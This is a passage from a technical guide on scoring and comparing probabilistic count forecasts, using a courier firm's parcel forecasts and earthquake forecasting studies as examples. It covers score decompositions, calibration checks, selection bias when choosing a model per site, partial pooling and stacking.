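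An influential count can also reveal a real fault. Werner and colleagues tested three related Italian earthquake forecasts that gave about half of the map cells a tiny constant rate, around 10⁻⁸ expected earthquakes per cell in two of them and 10⁻¹⁵ in the third. A uniform forecast would give each cell about 10⁻³. One earthquake in such a cell lowers the log-likelihood by about 11.5 nats relative to the uniform forecast, or 27.6 nats for the third model. In 1998–2002, seven of the ten earthquakes fell in cells where these models had higher rates than the uniform forecast, yet a single earthquake was enough to give each model a poor spatial score. The same thing happened in other periods, so the models' rates were too low across large areas. Raising the minimum rate to 10⁻⁵ would reduce the loss from one such earthquake to 4.6 nats.

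The penalty for an extreme count sometimes depends on the scoring method. In *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025) simulated 100,000 earthquake catalogues for every month from 2000 to 2023, but some cells had more earthquakes than in any simulation. To handle these counts, they tried extending the tail with a power law, assigning a fixed minimum probability, and leaving the counts out. The ranking of their two models was sensitive to this choice. If the firm needs such a rule, it should repeat the comparison with a different one.

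In a plot of the cumulative log-likelihood difference over time, a steady advantage appears as a line that keeps rising, and an advantage from one event appears as a single jump. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) also reports the share of events at which the model gained, to help tell these cases apart.

If the result depends on one count, the firm should first check for a recording error and, if there is one, correct it for both models. If the count is real, it stays in the headline total, because rare counts are part of what the models have to forecast. The firm can then make clear that the lead is evidence about one event by writing, for example, "A leads by 40 nats, of which 35 come from one day at one site; without that count the lead is 5, with a standard error of 12."

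### Level against allocation

A model can forecast too many parcels overall, or it can forecast the right number and put them at the wrong sites. The split of Poisson scores into a part for the depot's total and a part for the sites' shares separates these two errors. It applies to each model's own log-likelihood as well as to the difference between two. With M and π(s) again standing for the forecast total and a site's share of it, substituting μ(s) = M · π(s) gives

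Σ [ y(s) · log μ(s) − μ(s) − log y(s)! ]

= [ Y · log M − M − log Y! ] + [ log Y! − Σ log y(s)! + Σ y(s) · log π(s) ].

The first bracket is the Poisson log-probability of the total count Y. The second is the multinomial log-probability of dividing Y events among the sites with probabilities π(s). The derivation only requires adding and subtracting log Y!.

Suppose two sites have true means of 10 and 90. The expected losses against the true forecast, in nats, are:

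| Forecast | Total | Shares | Loss from the total | Loss from allocation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 85 | 100 | 15%, 85% | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 11 and 99 | 110 | 10%, 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 16.5 and 93.5 | 110 | 15%, 85% | 0.47 | 1.09 | 1.56 |

The loss from the total is 100 · log(100/M) − (100 − M), and the loss from allocation is 100 · Σ π · log(π/π′), where π′ is the forecast share. The first forecast misses by 5 parcels at each site but loses more than twice as much as the second, because its forecast of 15 parcels at the quiet site is 50% too high.

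The firm can split the second bracket again, into the division of parcels among days and the division of each day's parcels among sites. It can correct an error in the period total with a single factor, an error among days with a better calendar, and an error among sites with better information about the sites. Model B's error is entirely in the period total, so dividing its forecasts by 1.1 would remove all of model A's expected lead of 197 nats. That lead is therefore no evidence that model A's holiday and weather data help. In practice the firm would have to estimate the factor from dates before the heldout period.

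The split is exact for Poisson forecasts, and for negative binomial forecasts in which all sites share one random factor. It does not hold when each site has its own independent negative binomial distribution. In that case, the firm can apply the split to the Poisson scores of the two models' means, which are valid for comparing expected counts whatever the distribution. On a day with no events the allocation term is zero, so that day only helps compare the models' forecasts of the total.

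Earthquake forecasters use separate tests for the two parts. The N-test checks whether the total number of earthquakes is consistent with the forecast, and the S-test checks whether their locations are. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) made the same separation for California by rescaling each forecast so that its 7,682 cells summed to one. The older L-test uses the joint log-likelihood, and *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts* (Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades, 2010) showed that a forecast can look consistent with the data overall even though its spatial part is not.

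Werner and colleagues explain that a model that forecasts too many earthquakes can easily pass the L-test. The test compares the observed log-likelihood with the values expected under the model, and rejects the model only if the observed value is too low. Forecasting too many earthquakes lowers the expected values. In 1998–2002, only one of the twelve Italian forecasts failed the L-test, but four failed a conditional version that fixed the number of earthquakes at the observed number. One of those four predicted too many earthquakes and put them in the wrong places. The forecast that failed the ordinary test predicted too few, and it passed the conditional one.

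These tests check one model at a time, so they can't replace the score difference. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the tests also assume Poisson counts. A model with perfect means can therefore fail, and a model that passes can still be worse than one that fails.

### Better means or better spread

Model A may lead because its expected counts are closer to the truth, or because its distributions have a more suitable width. To find out, the firm can keep each model's means and rescore both with the same dispersion r. Let L(μ, r) be the heldout log-likelihood of negative binomial forecasts with means μ and dispersion r. Then the part of the lead that comes from the means is

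L(μA, r) − L(μB, r),

and the rest comes from the spread. If the lead survives, A has better means. If it disappears, B only needs a better dispersion parameter.

Take the 180 suburban sites over 56 days, where counts are negative binomial with mean 5 and r = 10. Suppose A is right and a rival has means 10% too high and also uses Poisson distributions. The expected scores, relative to A's, are:

| Forecast means | Negative binomial, r = 10 | Poisson |
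|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −463 |
| 10% too high | −154 | −699 |

A leads the rival by 699 nats. With r = 10 for both, the lead falls to 154 nats, so about a fifth of it comes from the means. With Poisson distributions for both, the lead is 236 nats, so the means account for about a third. Most of the lead comes from the spread in both cases, but the exact split depends on the common dispersion. The firm should use a value fitted on the training dates and report how much the split changes with other values.

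*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) includes a simulated case in which one model has a higher log-likelihood only because of the spread of its forecasts. Two versions of a model for airline routes had the same mean absolute error, 0.342, but the version that widened its distributions for overdispersed data had a mean log-likelihood of −0.529, compared with −0.552 for the other. In the same paper, estimating a separate Poisson rate for each route, instead of one rate for all, cut the mean absolute error from 0.381 to 0.337 but slightly lowered the log-likelihood, from −0.624 to −0.627.

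Alim tested the upper tail directly. In the 144-week test period, six of 2,448 cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes. ETAS, the earthquake-triggering model behind LM and FCM in the Italian comparison, expected only 0.72 such cell-weeks with Poisson distributions. Adding one dispersion parameter raised the expected number to 4.45, which is consistent with the observed six. Simulating the aftershocks within each week also reproduced the tail, but it forecast about a quarter too many earthquakes in total, so it improved the spread and worsened the mean. Data from 2024 to September 2026, which Alim had not used for fitting, were again inconsistent with the Poisson forecasts.

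A wider distribution can hide an error in the mean when data are few. Werner and colleagues first ran their N-tests with Poisson distributions, then repeated them with each forecast's own mean and the same variance for all of them, estimated from past earthquakes. One forecast whose mean was far too low failed in four of five ten-year periods under the Poisson distribution but passed in all five under the wider one. Over 57 years, it failed even with the wider distribution.

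### The probability integral transform for counts

Calibration means that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply. The probability integral transform (PIT) checks this for the whole distribution by finding where each outcome falls in its forecast's cumulative probabilities. If the forecasts are correct, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for continuous outcomes but not for counts, because the cumulative probability of a count jumps at each whole number. Picking a random position within the jump solves this, but the result then changes from run to run. Czado and colleagues' non-randomised version instead spreads each count evenly over its jump.

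Each observed count y contributes one unit of weight to the histogram, spread evenly from P(y − 1) to P(y), where P(k) is the forecast probability of a count of k or less. If the forecast is Poisson with mean 4, the weight for a count of 4 is spread from 0.433 to 0.629. With ten equal bins, 34% of that weight falls between 0.4 and 0.5, 51% between 0.5 and 0.6, and 15% between 0.6 and 0.7. The histogram is the average over all counts, and correct forecasts should give about 10% in each bin.

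Paul and Meyer include a simulation by Czado and colleagues in their R software. The true counts are negative binomial with mean 5 and r = 2, and three forecasts have the right mean but different spreads. The expected shares in the outer bins are:

| Forecast | Lowest bin | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 29% | 20% | U, too narrow |
| Negative binomial, r = 2 | 10% | 10% | Flat, correct |
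| Negative binomial, r = 1 | 5% | 7% | Hump, too wide |

A histogram that slopes down means that the forecasts are too high, since the outcomes fall mostly in the lower part of the forecast distributions, and one that slopes up means that they are too low. Real histograms often mix these shapes. In *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations* (2021), the histogram for county populations was high in the middle and low towards 1, which indicates that the forecasts were somewhat too wide and their upper limits too high.

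A flat histogram does not show that a model is good, because calibrated forecasts can still contain little information. In Held and Meyer's week-ahead influenza forecasts, the three methods with the best log scores had a peak in the first bin, a sign of bias or too little spread. Facebook's prophet had no such peak, and its mean log score was about 0.3 nats worse.

The histogram is also nearly useless at very quiet sites. At a village shop with a true mean of 0.01, a forecast of 0.02 is double the true rate but would still give a nearly flat histogram, with 10.1% of the mass in each of the first nine bins and 9.1% in the last.

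Pooling sites of different volume in one histogram can hide opposite errors. Suppose the forecasts for the 20 city-centre sites are far too narrow because they are Poisson when the true r is 10, and the forecasts for the 180 suburban sites have standard deviations 12% too large. By a normal approximation, every bin of the pooled histogram would hold between 9.4% and 10.4%. Separate histograms would show a deep U for the city centre, with about 31% in each outer bin, and a slight hump for the suburbs. The firm should draw one histogram for each type of site.

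### Reliability curves for expected counts

A reliability curve plots the average outcome against the forecast mean, so it still works when most counts are zero. Among all site-days with a forecast of 0.7 parcels, the average count should be 0.7. Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst has to group them. Brehmer and colleagues do this with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the forecasts from low to high and merges neighbours whenever the average outcome would otherwise fall. If forecasts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are followed by counts of 2, 1, 5 and 6, the algorithm merges the first two and the curve takes the values 1.5, 1.5, 5 and 6.

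A curve below the diagonal means the forecasts are too high, and a curve above it means they are too low. If low forecasts are too low and high forecasts are too high, the model is overconfident, and its curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. An underconfident model gives the opposite pattern. Chance also moves the curve, so Brehmer and colleagues draw a band showing where it would fall if the forecasts were calibrated. Of the five Italian models, LM had a curve that stayed mostly inside its band, while the curves for FCM, LG and SMA often left theirs.

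The same algorithm splits a model's mean score into parts:

mean score = score of a constant forecast + discrimination − miscalibration.

Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall average count. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. Multiplying every LM forecast by 4 left discrimination unchanged and greatly increased miscalibration. In the firm's example, B's forecasts are always 1.1 times A's, so the two have the same discrimination and B scores lower entirely because of miscalibration. Recalibration uses the heldout outcomes, so it can help diagnose why B scores lower, but the recalibrated score is not a fair new score for B.

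Pooling can mislead here as well. If a model forecasts 5 parcels at 180 sites, 90 with a true mean of 4 and 90 with a true mean of 6, the average outcome is 5 and the curve lies on the diagonal. Separate curves for groups of sites would reveal the errors if the forecasts are too high in some groups and too low in others.

### The Murphy diagram

The remaining question is whether A's means are better for every use or only for some. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, introduced the Murphy diagram to answer it. For a threshold θ, a forecast mean x and an outcome y, the elementary penalty is

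|y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and 0 otherwise.

A user who acts whenever the expected count exceeds θ incurs this penalty when the forecast leads to the wrong decision. The diagram plots each model's average penalty against θ, and lower values are better.

Suppose A forecasts 3 parcels, B forecasts 6, and 5 arrive. At a threshold of 4, A's forecast leads to the wrong decision and a penalty of 1, while B has no penalty. At a threshold of 5.5, A has no penalty and B's is 0.5. When the penalty is plotted against the threshold θ on a logarithmic axis, the area under A's curve is 0.554 and the area under B's is 0.088. The difference, 0.466, equals B's lead in Poisson log-likelihood. Brehmer and colleagues use this relationship to connect the diagram to the total score.

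If one model's curve is lower at every threshold, that model has the better average under every score that is suitable for forecasts of a mean. Ehm and colleagues show that a finite number of thresholds is enough to check this for a given data set. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score. Curves often cross with real forecasts, and each of the five Italian models was best over some range of thresholds. The gap between two curves is also subject to chance, so Ehm and colleagues plot it with a confidence band.

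The diagram uses only the forecast means, so it doesn't measure spread. Two models with the same means have identical curves even if one is Poisson and the other negative binomial. When the curves cross, the firm should compare them at the thresholds it acts on. If it sends a second van whenever it expects more than 80 parcels, the model with the lower curve at 80 is better for that decision, even if the other has the higher total log-likelihood.

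## One model for all sites or a different model for each

If the courier firm uses a table of score differences to choose model A or B separately for each site, its forecasts can score lower on new counts than if it used one model everywhere. For example, suppose the counts at 200 sites are Poisson with a true mean of 10 events each, and A forecasts a mean of 10 and B a mean of 11. B scores higher by chance at about 83 sites. On the counts used to choose, the site-by-site choice scores about 20 nats higher in total than A alone. Over the next period of the same length, it scores about 3.9 nats lower on average, because A is the right model at all 200 sites.

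### Selection bias

B leads by an average of 0.24 nats at the 83 sites it wins, or about 20 nats in total, and this lead is due entirely to chance. In the next period, the counts at those sites average 10 again, so A leads by an average of 0.047 nats per site, or 3.9 nats in total. The selection period therefore makes the rule look about 24 nats better than it is.

This is the same bias as in tuning on the test period, except that the firm makes 200 choices instead of one. At each site, the higher of two noisy scores exceeds, on average, the better model's expected score.

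The rule improves slowly with more data. With ten periods of counts (100 events per site), it still picks B at 32% of the sites and loses 3.0 nats in each later period. With 100 periods, it loses 0.6 nats in each later period. Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Déjà vu* that when two models differ little, the choice between them may be purely due to chance.

The rule does better if the sites really differ. Suppose A is right at 100 sites, and at the other 100 the true mean is 10% higher, so B is right there. The firm chooses on one period and uses its choices in another of the same length:

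| Events per site where A is right | Correct choices where A is right | Correct choices where B is right | Share of the possible gain over A everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 54% | 14% |
| 100 | 68% | 70% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 94% | 88% |

The firm's possible gain from using the right model at every site is only 4.8 nats in total at 10 events per site. Choosing a model separately for each site achieves 0.7 nats of that.

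### Testing whether the sites differ

The statistic Q gives a first test of whether noise explains all the scatter between the S sites. If it does, Q should be near S − 1. An excess over S − 1 gives an estimate of how much the sites truly vary.

Let x(s) = D(s)/V(s) be a site's score difference per expected event, and v(s) = (SD(s)/V(s))² its noise variance. The variance of the true differences between sites, τ², is then approximately

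τ² = ( Q − (S − 1) ) / ( Σ 1/v(s) − Σ 1/v(s)² / Σ 1/v(s) ),

or zero if this is negative. Here Q should use the average of the x(s) weighted by 1/v(s), which for Poisson counts and a constant ratio between the forecasts is the same as the overall difference per event. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published this estimate in 1986 for combining clinical trials.

Two things can make Q large without any lasting difference between the sites. At very low counts, Q varies more than the usual approximation implies. For 200 village shops its standard deviation is about 28, rather than the approximation's 20, so the firm should simulate Q from the forecasts. A road closure that lasts all eight weeks also raises Q, because the planned noise covers only disturbances that come and go daily.

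As a second check, the firm can estimate τ² without v. It splits the heldout period into two halves and computes each site's difference per event in each half. For each site, it multiplies the two differences' deviations from their half's mean across sites, then averages these products over sites. Independent noise cancels out of this average, which leaves an estimate of τ². The firm should do this separately for each type of site, because noise from village shops would otherwise dominate the estimate. A disturbance that spans both halves will still look like a real difference.

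### Partial pooling

Once the firm has τ², it can estimate each site's true difference as a compromise between the site's own result and the average:

estimate for site s = w · x(s) + (1 − w) · average, with w = τ² / (τ² + v(s)).

The estimate for a site with little noise is mostly its own result, and the estimate for a noisy site is roughly the average. When every site has the same v, w is 1 − (S − 1)/Q. With 200 sites, a Q of 300 gives each site's own result a weight of 0.34, and a Q of 199 or less gives it no weight. In that case the firm uses the model with the better average at every site, which is the right decision in the 200-site example. The firm doesn't need to wait for Q to become significant, because weak evidence of variation produces a small w.

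Suppose the courier firm's average difference is 4.7 nats per 1,000 expected parcels in A's favour, and τ is 5. The planned noise has a standard deviation of 4.3 at a city-centre site, 7.0 at a suburban site and 127 at a village shop.

| Site | Observed difference per 1,000 parcels | w | Pooled estimate | Model to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −6 | 0.57 | −1.4 | B |
| Suburb | −6 | 0.34 | +1.1 | A |
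| Village, one parcel in 56 days | −70 | 0.0015 | +4.6 | A |

With the same observed difference, the estimate favours B in the city centre and A in the suburb. The village shop would need 19 parcels in 56 days, against an expected 0.56, for the estimate to favour B.

The pooled estimate of the benefit is also more cautious. At the city-centre site, B led by 20 nats over the 56 days, but the expected gain from switching to B is 4.7 nats over the next 56. The estimate has a standard deviation of 3.3 per 1,000 parcels, so the probability that B is the better model there is only about two thirds.

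At low counts, estimating v from a site's own counts is risky because v and x then depend on the same few events. A village shop with no parcels has an estimated noise variance of zero, so w becomes 1 and the least informative site's result gets full weight. The problem is still serious at around 10 events per site. A site that happens to get 4 events appears less noisy than one that gets 17, so it receives more weight in the average, and the sites with few events are the ones where the lower forecast scored well. In the 200-site example, this raises the average lead of A from 0.047 nats per site to about 0.157. The firm should instead use the planned noise variance, calculated from the forecasts and a dispersion value pooled over similar sites.

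Pooling has been tried on a related problem in online experiments. Companies test many product changes, launch the ones that look best and then find that the effects were smaller than measured. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates from 167 experiments at Meta with the results of repeat experiments. Pooling with the formula above cut the mean absolute error by 12%. Letting the strength of pooling vary between experiments cut it by 21%.

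They also show that the pooled estimates need no further correction for having picked the best ones if the true effects come from the distribution the formula assumes. For the firm, that means the true differences are roughly normally distributed around one average. If most sites are alike but five shops next to a university behave quite differently, the formula will pull those five too far towards the average. The version with varying strength did better in simulations where a few effects were much larger than a normal distribution allows.

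### Choosing by group

The firm can also choose one model for each group of sites. It needs to define the groups by volume, region or type of shop before looking at the scores. Grouping sites by how well B did would bring back the selection bias.

If B's forecasts are 10% too high everywhere and sites vary independently, A's expected lead is more than four standard deviations in the city centre and in the suburbs. Choosing a model for each of the firm's three types of site would therefore almost always select A in those two. For the 200 village shops together, the choice would be wrong about 30% of the time, but using B there would lower their total expected log-likelihood by only half a nat per period.

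Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe grouping as a middle course between one model for all series and one for each. They use a standard bound on how much worse a fitted rule can do on new data than on old:

error on new data < error on old data + √( (log H + log(2/δ)) / (2N) ).

H is the number of rules the procedure could have picked, N is the number of observations, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Choosing between A and B once for all sites gives H = 2. Choosing separately at each of 200 sites gives H = 2²⁰⁰, so log H is 200 times as large. Choosing separately for each of three groups of sites makes log H three times as large as it is for a single choice. The bound assumes independent observations and errors between 0 and 1, so it is a poor guide to the size of the problem in nats, but it does show why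 the number of separate choices matters even when each one is simple.

### Mixing the two distributions

Instead of choosing, the firm can mix the forecasts. If ω is A's share of the mixture, the forecast probability of a count k is

p(k) = ω · pA(k) + (1 − ω) · pB(k).

This is a valid predictive distribution, and the firm can score it like any other. With 10 events per site, the expected results over the next period, in nats relative to using A everywhere, are:

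| Rule | A right at all 200 sites | A right at 100, B right at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B everywhere | −9.4 | +0.2 |
| The model that scored higher at each site | −3.9 | +0.7 |
| Equal mixture everywhere | −2.4 | +2.5 |
| The right model at each site | 0 | +4.8 |

In both cases, the equal mixture beats choosing a model for each site, even though it uses no data from the sites. This is because a forecast's loss under the log score is roughly proportional to the square of its error. The mixture is halfway between the two models, so where one model is right, the mixture's loss is about a quarter of the other model's.

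Stacking estimates the share from data. It picks the ω that maximises

Σ log( ω · pA(y) + (1 − ω) · pB(y) )

over the counts set aside for choosing. Stacking was long limited to point forecasts, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) extended it to whole distributions. One share for all sites has little room to overfit when there are thousands of counts. With small datasets stacking can struggle even with regularisation, according to *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026).

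A separate share for each site is a different matter. If a site contributes a single count, the sum has one term, which is largest when ω is 0 or 1. Separate stacking is then the same as picking the winner. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, make this point for weights that vary too freely, and propose partial pooling of the shares instead. For two models, their method gives each site a number α(s), the log odds of A's share:

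ω(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(s))), with α(s) drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The data determine μ and σ along with the α(s). As σ shrinks to zero, all sites get the same share, and as it grows, each site gets its own. A site needs many counts to move far from the common share.

The posterior density is infinite at σ = 0, so an optimiser searching for the most probable values would report the same shares for every site, whatever the data. Yao and colleagues avoid this by drawing samples from the whole posterior distribution and averaging the shares. The Python package *BayesBlend* (2024) implements both ordinary and hierarchical stacking.

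Hierarchical stacking was tested on polls for the 2016 US presidential election, with eight forecasting models and the states as sites. Each week, the models' shares were set using the previous four weeks of polls and scored on the next week's polls. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score, followed by one set of shares for all states, then separate shares for each state, then the single best model. Separate shares were unstable in states with few polls but did well in Florida and North Carolina close to election day, when polls were plentiful. Where polls were scarce, common shares did about as well as hierarchical stacking.

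In the Bangladesh well survey, the shares of five models in a mixture varied with household characteristics. Only 7% of respondents had a high school education or more, so without pooling, the shares for these households depended largely on chance. Nearly all the unpooled shares were 0 or 1. The unpooled mixture had a better log score than the single best model, but the worst calibration of the four methods. This example is further from the firm's problem because the test households were a random part of the same survey rather than later data.

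### Testing a selection rule on a further heldout period

A rule for choosing or mixing models is also a model, so the firm has to score it on counts it did not use to set up the rule.

1. Divide the dates into three blocks, one to fit the models, one to set up the rule and one to test it. With 56 heldout days, the firm might use four weeks to set up the rule and four to test it. It can get more out of the same data by rolling forward: each Monday it applies the rule to all earlier heldout weeks, then scores the coming week.
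2. Write down the whole rule before the test begins, including the groups, the way of estimating τ² or the shares, and what happens at sites without enough history.
3. Score the rule's forecasts next to three simple alternatives: A everywhere, B everywhere and an equal mixture. The main comparison is with whichever single model did better in the selection block.
4. Add up the differences over all sites for each day or week and estimate the standard error from those sums. In the 200-site example, the loss from choosing site by site averages 3.9 nats with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so one further period would show the rule behind A about 92% of the time.
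5. Use the test block once, for one rule.

### Evidence on selection rules

In *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) compared individual selection, which chooses a method for each series, with aggregate selection, which uses one method for all of them. They tested 12 simple methods on 998 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. They used the first 48 months for fitting, the next 42 for comparing methods and the last 36 for testing, and updated both the data and the choices of method as they moved through the test period.

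Choosing the best method for every series would have cut the median percentage error from 7.3% for the best single method to 5.3%. Practical selection rules achieved little of this reduction. The study recommends selecting individually from a large pool of dissimilar methods, which lowered the error from the benchmark's 7.5% to about 7.1%, a relative reduction of 4.7%.

Even this figure is probably too favourable, because Fildes and Petropoulos chose the recommended strategy for its low error on the test data. They then applied their recommendations to 251 series from a British maker of household products. The overall gain was 5%, but the recommended strategies beat the benchmark in only half the subgroups, and a plain average of all the methods did very well.

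The study does show when individual selection, which chooses a method for each series, works better than aggregate selection, which chooses one method for all. It tested every pool of two or more of the 12 methods. Where one method was among the top three on a series' earlier data, aggregate selection won in 66% of the pools. Among the remaining series, individual selection won in 74%. The pools overlap heavily, so these percentages are much weaker evidence than the same percentages from independent trials. Individual selection also needed methods with dissimilar errors and a ranking of methods that stayed stable over time. Choosing by fit to the training data was the worst rule, and choosing by past forecast errors averaged over all horizons was the best.

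*Model combinations through revised base-rates* (Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis, 2021) uses 95,434 series to show how often individual selection picks the wrong model. Among six candidates for yearly series, the model that did best on a series' validation period was also the best one later for only about 22% of the series. Picking at random would have been right for 17%, and always choosing the model that was most often best would have been right for 31%.

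Yet that most frequent winner had the largest average error, as the top row shows. The errors are absolute errors divided by those of a simple benchmark, and lower is better:

| Rule | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent winner, used for every series | 3.512 | 1.192 | 0.988 |
| Winner on each series' validation period | 3.358 | 1.179 | 0.942 |
| Equal average of all models | 3.231 | 1.174 | 0.948 |
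| Average weighted by results across all series | 3.251 | 1.159 | 0.925 |

The weights in the last row come from a table of results on other series. If model 3 won on a series' validation period, the weight of model 5 is the share of the other series where model 3 also won for which model 5 was later best. This uses the series' own result but corrects it with the results on other series, much as partial pooling does. This weighting beat individual selection at all three frequencies, though the equal average was slightly better than both for yearly data.

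Islam and Mohammed, whose ranking of methods reversed between totals and customers, also measured how much their firm's selection rule reduces forecast error. For each customer, the rule scores every method on earlier dates, drops methods with too little history or too much bias, and averages the forecasts of the three best. They compared the rule with the firm's old baseline, used for every customer, and with the best single method for each customer and date, chosen in hindsight. The average scaled error was 0.946 for the baseline, 0.724 for the rule and 0.540 for the hindsight choice, so the rule closed 55% of the gap between the other two. On the M5 store data it closed 64.7%, or 60.5% when the periods used for choosing did not overlap.

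Using one good method for every customer closed 52% to 54% of the same gap, so most of that gain did not come from choosing a method for each customer. The baseline ranked 23rd of 25 methods on individual customers, so almost any sensible replacement would have improved on it a lot. The rule also averages three methods, which helps by itself.

The ceiling is not a realistic target either, because choosing in hindsight benefits from chance. Choosing this way across 200 sites looked 20 nats better than A even when nothing could have beaten A. Some of the remaining 45% is therefore noise that no rule could capture. All three studies measured errors in point forecasts rather than scoring the probabilities of counts, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to choose than of how many nats choosing could gain.

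### When separate models win

There is still a good case for treating sites separately. *Aggregate selection, individual selection, and cluster selection* (Vangumalli, Nikolopoulos and Litsiou, 2021) reports that using one method for all series tends to be more robust because choosing a method for each series overfits. That overfitting shrinks as each site's history grows, but the error from forcing one model on different sites remains.

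A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a shared model is wrong by a fraction e at one site, and a local model just estimates that site's mean from n past events. For Poisson counts, the shared model loses about V · e²/2 nats over a period with volume V. The local model's estimate has a relative variance of 1/n, so it loses about V/(2n) on average. The local model is better when

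n > 1/e².

If the shared model is 10% off at a site, 100 events are enough to justify a separate model there, or an effective volume of 100 when counts are overdispersed. With a dispersion parameter r of 10 for daily counts, reaching that volume takes about 12 days at a city-centre site, 30 days in a suburb and 27 years at a village shop.

These 100 events are far fewer than the 1,600 or so needed before a correct model reliably scores higher than one that is 10% off. So a local model can be the better choice on average long before the scores at that site could show it. The firm would have to justify local models by their total score over many similar sites. The calculation assumes that the site's mean stays constant. If it drifts, old events are less informative and the local model needs recent ones.

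Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a single shared model can reproduce any set of forecasts that separate models would give, provided it can use each series' whole history. If it uses only the last seven days, two shops with the same counts in that week get the same forecast, even if one always doubles its sales in December. A longer history can remove this problem. In their tests on benchmark data, shared linear models that used long histories were competitive with methods fitted to each series and had about a thousandth of the parameters.
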